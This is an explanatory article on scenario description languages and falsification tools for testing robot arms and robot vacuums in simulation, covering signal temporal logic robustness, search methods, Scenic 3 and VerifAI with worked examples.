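# Scenario description languages and falsification tools for testing robot manipulation

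## What scenario languages and falsification tools do

Scenario description languages and falsification tools are software for testing machines in simulation before they work around people. A tester uses a scenario description language to write a short program that describes a family of test situations. A falsification tool searches such a family for a situation in which the machine breaks a stated rule. Engineers developed both mainly for cars, aircraft and other control systems, and researchers have since applied them to robot arms and home robots.

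### A glass, a table and a hand

Suppose a robot arm has to move a glass from one side of a table to the other without hitting the hand of a person reaching across. An obvious way to test the arm is to set up perhaps twenty situations manually and watch what it does in each.

Twenty is very few. Even a crude description takes six numbers, two for the position of the glass and four for the hand (where along the table's edge it enters, in which direction, how fast, and when). Ten values for each number give a million combinations. At 30 seconds of computing per simulated run, one machine would need 347 days to try them all, and the grid would still be coarse. A hand moving at 0.4 m/s covers 20 cm in half a second, so starting it half a second later can turn a clear miss into a collision. Real hands also slow down and change direction, which these six numbers don't describe. Corso, Moss and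 colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the machine and its surroundings act on each other over time, so a failure is a whole sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences is combinatorially large. In a mature system, the failing sequences may also be extremely rare. Hand-built tests can miss them because testers build the situations they already worry about, and the arm's designers probably worried about the same ones.

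A *scene* is one fully specified arrangement of objects, robot and people, ready to load into a simulator. In one scene, the glass might be 12 cm from the left edge, with the arm at rest and the hand due to enter from the far side after 1.5 seconds. A *scenario program*, written in a language such as Scenic, defines a probability distribution over scenes, and often over how the people and robots in them behave. For the glass problem, it might place the glass anywhere on the left half of the table and let the hand enter anywhere along the far edge at 0.2 to 0.8 m/s. A *sampler* chooses which scene to simulate next.

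The *policy* is the controller under test, the software that turns observations into arm movements. The *simulator* computes what happens when the policy runs in the chosen scene and records the run. The *specification* is a rule the arm must follow, written so that a program can check it. The *monitor* is the program that reads the recorded run and reports whether the arm followed the rule, or by what margin. A *counterexample* is a scene in which the arm breaks the specification.

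Older falsification tools mostly varied an input signal instead of a scene. That makes sense for a car's transmission, because the tester can feed in any pattern of throttle and brake. But the tester can't freely choose the images that a camera-guided arm receives, because each image depends on where the arm has just moved. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the whole environment as the test input and leaves the simulator to generate the sensor readings. A scenario program is useful to this kind of falsifier because it defines which environments can be tested.

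### Writing the rule down

The rule "Do not hit the hand" is too vague for a monitor to check because it doesn't specify how close is too close, which part of the arm counts, or whether the rule still applies after the glass has arrived. Most falsification work specifies these details in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about measured quantities over time. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced STL in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, partly for circuit designers.

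The smallest STL formula, an atom, has the form *h* ≥ 0, where *h* is some number computed from the state of the system. For the rule "stay at least 0.15 m from the hand", *h* is the distance to the hand minus 0.15. Larger formulas combine atoms with "not" and "and", and with three operators that refer to time:

- always(a, b) φ: the formula φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds ahead.
- eventually(a, b) φ: φ holds at some moment in that window.
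- φ₁ until(a, b) φ₂: φ₂ becomes true at some moment in the window, and φ₁ holds up to that moment.

Of these operators, the grammar strictly needs only "until", because "eventually φ" is the same as "true until φ", and "always φ" is the same as "not eventually not φ". Papers usually write "always", "eventually" and "until" as G, F and U, or use a box for "always" and a diamond for "eventually".

For a three-second run, the arm's safety rule is always(0, 3) (hand distance ≥ 0.15), and its task rule is eventually(0, 3) (target distance ≤ 0.05). A tester who cares about the hand only until the arm delivers the glass would write (hand distance ≥ 0.15) until(0, 3) (target distance ≤ 0.05). Operators also nest. In a later paper, Maler and Ničković give the example of a circuit in which a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at least 300. The same pattern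 can require the arm to slow down within half a second of a hand appearing and stay slow for the next two seconds.

The time bounds matter for testing. A three-second recording can refute "the glass arrives within three seconds", but no finite recording can refute "the glass eventually arrives", because the glass might arrive after the recording stops.

A yes-or-no verdict tells a search very little, because two runs that both keep the rule look identical even if one of them nearly ended in a collision. The *robustness value* fixes this by giving the margin by which a run keeps or breaks a formula, positive when the run keeps it and negative when the run breaks it. Fainekos and Pappas developed the idea in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* for an older relative of STL, and Donzé and Maler (2010) treated real-valued signals in *Robust Satisfaction of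 Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. The standard rules, which Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) restate in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use nothing beyond minimum, maximum and a change of sign:

| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | the value of h at t |
| not φ | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of the two values |
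| always(a, b) φ | the minimum of φ's value from t + a to t + b |
| eventually(a, b) φ | the maximum of φ's value from t + a to t + b |
| φ₁ until(a, b) φ₂ | for each moment in the window, take the smaller of φ₂'s value then and φ₁'s minimum up to then; the result is the largest of these |

Here are two invented runs of the arm, with one reading per second and distances in metres. The glass moves the same way in both, but the hand comes closer in run B.

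| Time | Hand distance, A | Margin over 0.15, A | Hand distance, B | Margin over 0.15, B | Target distance, A and B | Margin under 0.05, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.40 | +0.25 | 0.40 | +0.25 | 0.60 | −0.55 |
| 1 s | 0.25 | +0.10 | 0.22 | +0.07 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| 2 s | 0.18 | +0.03 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 3 s | 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.28 | +0.13 | 0.01 | +0.04 |

The safety rule is an "always" rule, so its value is the smallest margin in the column, which is +0.03 for run A and −0.04 for run B. The task rule is an "eventually" rule, so its value is the largest margin, which is +0.04 in both runs. If the tester joins the two rules with "and", the combined value is the smaller of the two, +0.03 for A and −0.04 for B. Run A therefore satisfies the specification by 3 cm, while run B violates it by 4 cm, which makes run B's scene a counterexample even though the glass arrived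 as it should.

The "until" version has one more step, which is to take the largest of the values at the four moments. For run A these are −0.55, −0.30, −0.07 and +0.03, so the result is +0.03. For run B they are −0.55, −0.30, −0.07 and −0.04, so the result is −0.04. These results match the "and" version only because the glass reaches its target at the last reading. If it had arrived at one second, the hand's approach at two seconds would not have counted.

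Elimelech and colleagues describe a positive value as the radius of a tube around the recorded signal. Any other signal that stays within the tube would also keep the rule. In run A, both distances could be off by any amount under 3 cm at every reading without changing the verdict.

However, the score reflects only the worst moment of a run, so a run that comes within 18 cm of the hand once gets the same score as one that stays at that distance throughout. One requirement can also mask another. If the tester adds a limit on grip force, and the arm has 5 newtons to spare on force and 0.03 m to spare on distance, the minimum is 0.03, and changes in force don't affect the score until the force margin falls below 0.03 newtons. Putting the quantities on a common scale helps, but as Corso and colleagues point out, this requires knowing the range of each quantity, which the tester may not know beforehand.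 The minimum and maximum also put kinks in the score, so researchers have proposed smoother versions.

### Searching for a counterexample

With a robustness value available, looking for a failure becomes a problem of minimisation. Write *x* for everything the tester may vary, meaning the scene and any inputs during the run such as the path of the hand. Write M(*x*) for the recorded run and ρ(φ, M(*x*)) for its robustness value on the specification φ. Falsification is then

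minimise ρ(φ, M(*x*)) over all allowed *x*, and stop as soon as the value falls below zero.

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic falsification procedure as a loop. The tool proposes an input, simulates it, computes the robustness value, and adds both the input and the value to a history that guides the next proposal. The loop ends when a robustness value is negative or the simulation budget runs out.

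A path through time contains infinitely many numbers, so the tool must first reduce it to a few. Tools commonly set values at a handful of control points and interpolate between them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. With seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, the tool searches over ten numbers. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a peak speed of about 119.6 inside the window and a value of +0.42, which narrowly satisfies the rule. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, but the rule no longer applies by then. Full throttle at all seven points gives −0.21, a counterexample. For the arm, the tool would search over control points for the hand's path across the table, along with the numbers that fix the scene.

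Tools differ mainly in how they choose the next *x*:

- *Random search* draws each scene independently and ignores earlier results. It works when failures are common, and every cleverer method has to beat it.
- *Evenly spread sampling* also ignores the scores but places its points so that no large region of the space stays empty. One measure of success is the radius of the biggest ball that contains no tested point.
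- *Simulated annealing* makes a random change to the current scene and keeps the change if the score falls. It sometimes keeps a change that raises the score, with a probability that shrinks as the rise grows, so that the search can climb out of a dead end.
- The *cross-entropy method* draws a batch of scenes, picks out those with the lowest scores, and shifts its sampling distribution towards them before drawing the next batch.
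- *Bayesian optimisation* fits a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. It next simulates a scene for which the model predicts a low score or is very uncertain.
- *Surrogate-based search* fits a cheap model to past simulations, hunts for failures in that model, and then checks each suspect in the real simulator. When a suspect turns out to be false, the tool uses the result to improve the cheap model.

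The last two overlap, since the Gaussian process in Bayesian optimisation is itself a surrogate model. Which method suits the glass problem depends on how long a run takes and on what varies. If a simulation takes hours, a surrogate can quickly save more time than it takes to build. Corso and colleagues warn that Gaussian processes cope badly with large numbers of dimensions and samples, and a cluttered table soon has dozens of dimensions. Elimelech and colleagues also criticise most of these optimisers for assuming that every input is a number in a continuous range. This matters more for household scenes than for engines, because a household test may also vary the type of object next to the glass, such as a mug or a knife. Evolutionary algorithms, which recombine and mutate a population of test cases, can handle such choices.

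Other tools build the run piece by piece. They simulate a short stretch, try several disturbances, and continue from the more promising branches, either by growing a search tree or by training a second policy to cause failures. This suits a hand that can change course mid-run, but is less useful for varying the initial arrangement of the table.

### Tools for engines and aircraft

Much of this work builds on two toolboxes, Breach, which Alexandre Donzé introduced in 2010, and S-TaLiRo, which Yashwanth Annpureddy, Georgios Fainekos and colleagues introduced in 2011. Both test models of control systems against temporal logic rules. The models are typically built in Simulink, a graphical modelling environment that many control engineers use. Among later tools, the surrogate-based ARIsTEO extends S-TaLiRo, and ForeSee, which addresses the problem of mismatched units, uses Breach.

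Developers compare their tools every year in the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for software that tests and verifies systems mixing continuous motion with discrete switching. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) describe the current rules in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial, and uniform random search serves as the baseline. The organisers also re-run submitted counterexamples through an independent checker. That step is worth the trouble: the checker could not confirm some results of one tool, FalCAuN, partly because the tool looks at signals only at separate points in time and misses what happens in between. (The one-second readings in the table above have the same defect.)

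Random search, the baseline, found no counterexample to the speed-limit rule in any of its ten trials. For an engine-speed rule on the same car, it found one after about eight simulations on average. The organisers declared no winner in 2026 because the tools make different assumptions and some need tuning for each problem.

None of the competition's models is a robot arm. They include a car transmission, a fuel controller, an aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system, a steam condenser and a pacemaker, and most have only one or two input signals. Good results on them are weak evidence that a tool will work on a policy that uses camera images. Song and colleagues found problems even in much simpler systems than that. They took nine industrial control systems, trained neural-network controllers for them by reinforcement learning, and ran existing falsifiers on both the original controllers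 and the learned ones. They concluded that the falsifiers, mostly designed for traditional controllers, were not effective enough on the learned ones. The study dates from 2022 and newer tools may do better, but its results are a reason not to assume that methods tuned on engines will transfer to robots unchanged.

### Whether, how often, and never

People who read test results often confuse three questions: whether a failure exists, how often failures occur, and whether failure can be ruled out. Falsification answers only the first, and only when it finds a failure. A single scene in which the simulated arm comes too close to the hand shows that a failure exists in simulation, but whether the real arm would do the same depends on the quality of the simulator. If the search finds no failure, almost nothing follows. The budget may have been too small, or the optimiser may have searched the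 wrong part of the table, and the output would look the same if there were no failures to find. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* when they distinguish falsification from proof, noting that falsification guarantees nothing about correctness if it finds no counterexample.

The failure rate is the chance that a scene drawn from the scenario program leads to a broken rule, so it depends on the probabilities in the program as much as on the arm. For example, a tester might make the hand equally likely to enter anywhere along the table's edge because that is easy to write. People at real tables may reach differently, so the arm's failure rate there may differ from the one measured in testing.

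A falsifier's failure count is no substitute for an estimate of the failure rate. If 40 of the 100 scenes in a guided search fail, the failure rate is not 40 percent, because the search is designed to find failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsifiers also tend to converge on one failure, such as the most severe or the most likely, and leave other failures unexplored.

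Independent random draws do support an estimate of the failure rate, but many are needed. Suppose that N draws produce no failures. Corso and colleagues apply Hoeffding's general inequality, which limits the probability of a failure rate of p or more to 2·exp(−2Np²). Bringing that limit down to 5 percent for a rate of 1 in 100 takes about 18,400 clean runs. This bound is needlessly pessimistic when there are no failures. An arm that fails once in 100 scenes has a chance of 0.99 to the power N of completing N draws without a failure, which drops below 5 percent at 299 runs. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the same calculation gives about 30,000 runs, or ten days of computing at 30 seconds each.

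Importance sampling needs fewer runs to estimate the failure rate because it draws dangerous scenes more often, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose the scenario program puts the hand in an awkward corner in 2 percent of scenes, and the tester raises that to 50 percent. Each failure in the corner then counts as 2/50, or 0.04, of a failure. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail, all in the corner, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.04 / 1,000, or 0.4 percent.

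Besides checking whether a failure exists or estimating how often failures occur, a tester can look for the most likely failure, which is often the one an engineer wants to fix first. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the failure rate directly, since the process also finds individual failures and makes it easy to pick out the most likely of them. This is reasonable when the tester trusts the probabilities. But a tester who has no idea how people reach across tables can still learn something from a single counterexample.

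Only a proof that covers every scene the program allows can rule out failure. Formal verification supplies such proofs for some systems, but it requires a mathematical model of the system's internals, while falsification needs only inputs and outputs. Elimelech and colleagues note that whether a system can ever reach an unsafe state is undecidable in general, so proofs remain limited to fairly simple systems or to systems under special restrictions. Corso and colleagues consider networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for formal verification. Many robot arms now run learned policies of that size.

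Some tools attach statistical bounds to their searches, but a very low bound does not prove that no failure exists. Part-X, which took part in the competition, divides the input space into regions and estimates the share of the space that leads to failure. For a rule about the gaps between five cars, Khandait and colleagues report lower and upper bounds on that share that are both zero to the precision shown, even though Part-X found a counterexample in nine of its ten trials on the same rule.

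## Scenic and the robot vacuum

Scenic is a programming language for describing scenarios. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses a driving example to show why it is needed. If a tester places a dozen cars on a map at random, some will face sideways and others will overlap. The same happens on a table, where most random arrangements of a glass, a box and a knife leave them floating, tilted or stuck inside one another. The tester instead specifies how the objects relate to each other, and Scenic randomizes the rest. Its developers worked mainly on driving, and researchers still use it for that, for example in the benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026). But the language isn't limited to roads, because only general geometry is built in. Cars, roads and anything else specific to one simulator come from separate libraries.

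### A table in Scenic

This invented program follows the current syntax (version 3), with lengths in metres. Text after a # is a comment.

```
workspace = Workspace(RectangularRegion((0, 0, 0), 0, 4, 4))  # a 4 m by 4 m room
floor = workspace

class Glass:                     # defaults for every glass
    shape: CylinderShape()
    width: Range(0.06, 0.09)     # random, drawn anew for each glass
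    length: self.width           # the same number, so the glass is round
    height: 0.12

table = new Object on floor, with width 1.2, with length 0.8, with height 0.75
ego = new Glass on table
box = new Object left of ego by Range(0.02, 0.20), on table,
    with width 0.10, with length 0.20, with height 0.12,
    facing Range(-45, 45) deg
knife = new Object on table,
    with width 0.03, with length 0.22, with height 0.02,
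    facing Range(0, 360) deg

require (distance from knife to ego) < 0.25        # hard requirement
require[0.8] (distance from knife to ego) < 0.15   # soft requirement
```

The word "new" creates an object. Every object has properties such as position, orientation and width, and any property the tester leaves out takes its default from the object's class. A plain Object is a cube at the origin. The Glass class replaces some of those defaults. Scenic evaluates the defaults separately for each object, so two glasses would have independent widths. Within one glass, "self.width" reuses the width already drawn. If the class had used Range(0.06, 0.09) for both width and length, Scenic would have drawn the two values separately and most of the glasses would have been oval.

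The name "ego" marks the scene's reference object, which simulator interfaces usually also use as the camera's viewpoint. In a driving program it is the car under test, but here it is the glass, to keep the program short.

The phrases after an object's class are its *specifiers*. "On table" puts the center of the glass's base at a uniformly random point on the tabletop, so a glass can overhang the edge by up to half its width. "Left of ego by 0.05" leaves 5 cm between the sides of the box and the glass, measured before "facing" turns the box. "With" sets any other property.

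Some properties depend on others. Scenic can't place the box to the left of the glass until it has the box's width, because the centre of the box lies half a width beyond its near side. In an ordinary programming language, the tester would compute the width first and then pass it along. In Scenic, the specifiers can come in any order, and Fremont and colleagues describe how the language sorts them out:

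1. If two specifiers set the same property and neither gives way, Scenic reports an error.
2. It lists all the properties the object needs, both from the specifiers and from the class.
3. It assigns one specifier to each property, using the class default where the tester gave none.
4. It works out which properties depend on which, and reports an error if they form a circle.
5. It computes each property after the ones it depends on.

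Random values can appear almost anywhere in a Scenic program. Range(a, b) gives every number between a and b the same chance, Uniform picks from a list, and Normal draws from a bell curve. The main exception, according to the official Scenic tutorial, is control flow. Outside behaviours, an "if" statement or a "for" loop can't depend on a random value, so a single program can't use a loop to create a random number of toys for the vacuum test.

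### Which scenes come out

By default, Scenic requires objects to lie inside the workspace and not intersect. In the 2020 version, they also had to be visible from the ego object unless the tester switched that off. In the table program, a box turned by 45 degrees would intersect the glass at any gap under 3 cm, so Scenic discards such scenes. The tester adds further conditions with "require".

The resulting distribution is based on the scenes the program would generate if it ignored every requirement. Runs that break a hard requirement are removed, and the probabilities of the remaining runs are rescaled to add up to one. Fremont and colleagues give the example of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 with the requirement that it exceed 0.5, which results in a uniform distribution between 0.5 and 1.

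A requirement can also change a distribution that the tester thought was fixed. The line "new Glass on table" spreads the glass evenly over the tabletop, but the program also requires the knife to lie within 25 cm of the glass. A glass at a corner has only a quarter as much tabletop within that distance as a glass in the middle, so, ignoring collisions, the glass is four times as likely to stand at a given spot in the middle as at a corner. If the arm tends to fail near corners, the measured failure rate will be lower than it would be with the glass spread evenly.

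A soft requirement sets the minimum share of scenes that will meet a condition. With require[0.8], Scenic enforces the condition with probability 0.8 and otherwise ignores it. If the knife is within 15 cm of the glass in 30 percent of the scenes that meet every other requirement, it will be that close in all of the scenes where Scenic enforces the condition and in 30 percent of the others, or 86 percent overall. The minimum holds because Scenic makes this random choice once per scene and keeps it through every discarded draw. If it chose again after each discard, scenes that don't meet the condition would be accepted more often, and the share would fall to 68 percent.

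Scenic draws scenes by *rejection sampling*. According to its *Scene Generation* page, the tool first settles which soft requirements apply, then draws all the random values and checks the requirements. If any requirement fails, it discards the whole scene and draws again. This gives exactly the intended distribution and works with any condition a program can check.

Scenic discards every draw that breaks a condition. The two objects must lie within 25 cm of each other, which happens about one time in six when they are placed at random on this tabletop. The table must also fit in the room, and 44 percent of random positions would put part of it through a wall. With only these two conditions, Scenic needs between 11 and 12 draws per scene on average. If no scene can meet all the conditions, sampling never ends unless the tool has a limit. VerifAI's *Search Techniques* page gives a default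 limit of 2,000 draws for Scenic programs run through the toolkit.

*Pruning* reduces the waste by removing hopeless parts of the space before sampling starts. Fremont and colleagues describe four methods:

- *Containment.* Seen from above, the table's centre is at least 0.4 m from its edge in every direction, so the centre can't lie within 0.4 m of a wall. Removing that strip raises the share of positions that fit from 56 to 87.5 percent.
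- *Reachability.* A hand that moves at 0.8 m/s at most and must reach the glass within 2 seconds has to start within 1.6 m of it.
- *Orientation.* If two cars must face each other at short range, Scenic drops stretches of road that have no suitably angled road nearby.
- *Size.* If a group of cars needs a certain width, Scenic drops narrow roads that have no other road close enough to hold part of the group.

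The last two rely on a map divided into areas that each have one direction of travel, which a tabletop doesn't have.

Fremont and colleagues needed at most a few hundred draws, or a few seconds, for every reasonable scenario they tried, and pruning could cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more. Most of their scenarios were roads, and a cluttered kitchen counter may be harder. If a scene must meet ten independent conditions that each hold half the time, only one draw in 1,024 will meet them all on average. ProbRobScene, a related language for robot manipulation, uses convex geometry to help with sampling.

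### Behaviours

The program so far describes only a still arrangement. A *behaviour* describes what a person or another moving object does during the run. This one could drive a simulated hand:

```
behavior ReachForGlass(trigger=0.5):
    speed = Range(0.2, 0.8)
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
        wait
    while True:
        take MoveHandAction(speed)
```

The hand waits until the arm has carried the glass to within half a metre, then moves. MoveHandAction is a made-up name for a command that the simulator's interface would have to supply. At each time step, Scenic runs every behaviour up to its next "take" or "wait", sends the chosen actions to the simulator, lets the simulator advance by one step, and reads back where everything is. Unlike a hand that follows a path fixed in advance, this one can react to what the arm has just done.

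Loops and conditions inside a behaviour can depend on random values, because Scenic draws those values while the simulation runs. Here it draws the speed once, when the behaviour starts. If the tester had written Range(0.2, 0.8) in the last line, the hand would have changed speed at every step.

A tester can also add an *interrupt* to a behaviour without rewriting the rest of it. The interrupt pauses the behaviour when some condition becomes true, runs other instructions, and then resumes the behaviour where it stopped. For example, the hand could pull back whenever the gripper comes within 5 cm. If a behaviour has several interrupts, those written later take precedence, so the tester can put the most urgent reaction last.

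A Scenic program that includes behaviours defines a distribution over pairs, each consisting of a starting scene and a rule. The rule takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next actions of the people and moving objects. Their paths also depend on the simulator's physics, so the program doesn't define them.

### Why the vacuum could not go under the table

Before version 3.0, Scenic modelled the world as a flat plan, with a rectangle for each object. *GzScenic* (2021), which generates scenes for the Gazebo robot simulator, lists this as a limitation, since Scenic could not arrange objects in three dimensions and treated each object as its bounding box. The limitation matters little for driving scenes, where cars are rarely above or below one another.

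*3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot vacuum under a table. Before version 3.0, Scenic rejected this scene as a collision because the two objects' rectangles overlap when seen from above. It rejected a chair tucked under a table for the same reason. More computing time couldn't help, because the program gave these scenes a probability of zero. A tester could have set Scenic to allow collisions with the table, but then the vacuum might have started inside a table leg.

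Scenic 2's visibility check had a similar flaw. It tested whether the corners of an object's bounding box lay in the camera's field of view and ignored anything between the camera and the object, so a glass hidden behind a cereal packet counted as visible.

Scenic 3.0 gives each object a precise shape. The shape can be a *mesh*, a surface made of small triangles that the tester loads from a standard file. A table loaded this way has legs with empty space between them, whereas the table in the program above is a solid block. Checking whether two meshes intersect is slow, so Scenic first tries quick tests that settle the easy cases. Vin and colleagues report that these tests can make sampling 10 to 1,000 times faster. The existing pruning methods were still two-dimensional, and the developers left three-dimensional ones to future work.

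The new version checks visibility by tracing rays from the viewer towards the object and testing whether anything blocks them. The tester can set the density of the rays; denser rays take longer to trace but are less likely to miss a small gap.

Adding a third dimension also made specifiers harder to combine. The table program places the box "left of ego" and "on table", and both phrases set its position, which Scenic 2 would have reported as an error. In Scenic 3, "on" can modify a position that another specifier has already set, so Scenic first finds the point to the left of the glass and then projects it onto the tabletop.

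Orientation needed a different solution, because "left of" would align the box with the glass while "on" would align it with the tabletop. Each specifier sets a property with a numbered *priority*, and the lowest number takes precedence. "Left of" sets the object's reference orientation with priority 3, "on" with priority 2, and an explicit instruction from the tester with priority 1. Because "on" takes precedence over "left of", the box would stand flat on the table even if the glass beside it had fallen over.

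The last major addition concerns requirements over time. Scenic 2 could demand that a condition hold at every step of a run, or at some step. Anything more complicated needed a hand-written checking program. Scenic 3 accepts formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL whose atoms are conditions that are true or false at each step, without a margin. Its operators are "always", "eventually", "until" and "next". To keep the hand out of the arm's half of the table until the glass has arrived, a tester could write:

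```
require (hand not in armSide) until (ego in targetZone)
```

Vin and colleagues mention a rule about the order in which three cars enter an intersection. The rule took eight lines to write as a checking program but takes a single statement in LTL. Standard LTL describes runs that never end, so Scenic uses a variant for finite runs.

Scenic discards any run that breaks one of these "require" statements and samples another, whereas the falsifier keeps any run that breaks the specification as a counterexample. If a tester wrote the arm's 15 cm safety rule as a requirement, Scenic would discard every run that broke the rule, and the tester would see no violations. "Require" is for conditions on the test situation, such as when the hand may enter. Requirements over time also take more computation to enforce than requirements on the starting scene, because Scenic may have to simulate most of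 a run before rejecting it.

### 150 simulated rooms

Vin and colleagues tried the new version on the iRobot Create, a robot vacuum, using its default controller in the Webots simulator. The scenario program generates a room with four walls, a dining area and a living area. The dining area has a table of random width and length, with three chairs tucked in around it and a fourth lying on the floor. The living area has a coffee table in front of a couch. Both areas have gaps of random size, roughly as wide as the vacuum, so a small change in a gap can determine whether the vacuum fits through.

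The program then scatters small toy boxes, cylinders, cones and spheres around the room and adds a stack of three box toys as a taller obstacle. The vacuum starts at a random place on the floor. A "mutate" statement adds a little random noise to the positions and angles of the furniture so that it doesn't stand in neat rows. Several of these details needed Scenic 3. The paper shows sampled rooms, including one with a toy under the dining table and another with the vacuum under the coffee table.

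The specification required the vacuum to clean more than a third of the room within five minutes. In STL, this is eventually(0, 300) (coverage > 1/3), with time in seconds. Since the cleaned area can only grow, the largest margin comes at the end of the run, and the robustness value is the final coverage minus a third. A vacuum that cleans 40 percent of the room scores about +0.07, and one that cleans 30 percent scores about −0.03.

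The researchers tested rooms with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 toys, and ran 25 simulations for each number, or 150 in total. The average robustness value fell clearly as the number of toys increased. The share of runs that broke the rule reached 44 percent (11 of 25) with 16 toys.

Vin and colleagues call this falsification, but they report no guided search. They drew the rooms at random from the program, without using the results of earlier runs, and raised the number of toys themselves. They computed the robustness value for every run but used it only to describe the results. The experiment therefore shows that Scenic can describe a room well enough to expose failures, but not whether a search would find them faster.

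Because the rooms were not chosen to make the vacuum fail, 44 percent is a legitimate estimate of its failure rate in rooms that this program generates with 16 toys. The estimate is rough because 11 failures in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 25 to 65 percent. It also applies only to rooms like these, and real homes may have wider gaps or fewer toys on the floor. In some of the rooms, the vacuum may have started boxed in, so that no controller could have cleaned a third of the floor. Testing a second controller in the same rooms would have helped to distinguish poor cleaning from rooms where success was impossible.

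### VerifAI

A Scenic user who wants to search scenes with feedback can use VerifAI, a toolkit by several of the same researchers. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) designed it for systems with learned components, such as a neural network that interprets camera images. Nobody can write a precise rule for interpreting every image correctly, so VerifAI checks a rule about the whole system, for example that the car must not hit the cones. For the same reason, it searches over *features* rather than pixels. Features are meaningful quantities, such as an object's position or colour, which the simulator turns into images.

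VerifAI runs the usual falsification loop of sampler, simulator and monitor. The sampler chooses feature values, and VerifAI sends them to the simulator over a network connection and stores them with the monitor's score for each run. Because VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, testers can connect a new one without rewriting the search.

The monitor accepts rules in metric temporal logic, which, like the closely related STL, puts time limits on operators such as "always" and "eventually". It can return either a yes-or-no verdict or a margin. A tester can also write the monitor as a Python function. VerifAI's *Basic Usage* page shows how to set the number of simulations and the threshold below which a score counts as a violation.

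VerifAI's samplers are either *passive*, meaning they ignore earlier scores, or *active*, meaning they use them. The passive samplers include uniform random sampling and Halton sampling, which spreads its points evenly over the space. The active samplers include the cross-entropy method and Bayesian optimisation. Dreossi and colleagues list simulated annealing as passive, but the documentation lists it as active, which fits the usual form of the method because that form uses earlier scores.

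According to Dreossi and colleagues, passive samplers suit a tester who wants a varied set of failures, while active samplers are efficient at producing similar ones. An engineer who needs one example for a bug report might prefer an active sampler, but might not when collecting failures to retrain a network, since a hundred near-copies of one failure are likely to teach the network less than a hundred different ones.

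In their first example, a simulated test car had to drive around a broken-down car behind a row of traffic cones, and a neural network estimated the distance to the cones. The falsifier could vary the positions and angles of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the test car's speed and reaction time. Using the robustness value as a guide, it found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the test car changed lanes too late and crashed. The search could find this problem without anyone suspecting orange cars beforehand, but only because the researchers had included colour among the features to vary.

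VerifAI collects the counterexamples in an *error table*, with one row per counterexample and one column per feature. A second table holds the runs that satisfied the rule. The error table helps a tester find what causes the failures. For numerical features, VerifAI can apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the failures vary most. For unordered features, such as object types, it finds the most common values. If most rows for the cone test listed the car's colour as orange, the engineer could investigate colour as a possible cause. VerifAI can also use the table to steer the sampler towards particular areas of the feature space.

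In another experiment, Dreossi and colleagues tested a learned controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. They varied the cart's starting position and angle and the pole's mass and length, and the controller broke the rule in 38 of 1,000 runs. According to the main text, the reward function guided the sampling, but the figure's caption describes the 1,000 settings as randomly sampled. The resulting 3.8 percent is an estimate of the controller's failure rate over those ranges only if the caption is right.

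### Steering part of a program

VerifAI can take its features from a Scenic program. By default, it then draws scenes at random, as Scenic does, which makes Scenic a passive sampler. To use an active sampler, the tester has to mark the values that the sampler should control. *Scenic* (2020) calls these values *external parameters*. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) extended Scenic with them to test an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft on the ground.

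In the table program, the tester could hand over the gap between the box and the glass:

```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
gap = VerifaiRange(0.02, 0.20)
box = new Object left of ego by gap, on table, ...
```

The code "ce" selects the cross-entropy method. Without that line, Scenic defaults to Halton sampling, which is passive. Scenic's documentation lists three basic kinds of external parameter: a continuous range, a range of whole numbers, and a list of options. For the cross-entropy method, the tester can also supply a starting distribution, for instance if small gaps already look more dangerous.

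For each new scene, the external sampler first picks values for all the marked parameters, using the score of the previous scene. Scenic then draws everything else at random and checks the requirements. If the scene fails the check, the external sampler picks again. The tester can set the feedback value that the sampler receives after a failed check, so that a rejected scene doesn't count as a success.

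In this example, the search controls only the gap. The positions of the glass and the knife, the angle of the box and the width of the glass stay random. A 4 cm gap may therefore produce a near miss in one run and a comfortable margin in the next, because the knife lies elsewhere. The sampler receives only the gap and the score, so the random values act as noise. When few parameters are marked and the scene has a lot of clutter, that noise may hide the effect of the marked parameters. Marking more values reduces the noise but gives the search more dimensions to cover.

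The tester has to define some values differently before the search can choose them. "On table" draws a random point from a surface, and a surface isn't one of the three kinds of external parameter, so the tester has to write the glass's coordinates as explicit ranges. The search also can't choose the hand's speed in the earlier behaviour as written, because Scenic draws it only once the simulation is running. The tester would have to define the speed outside the behaviour and pass it in.

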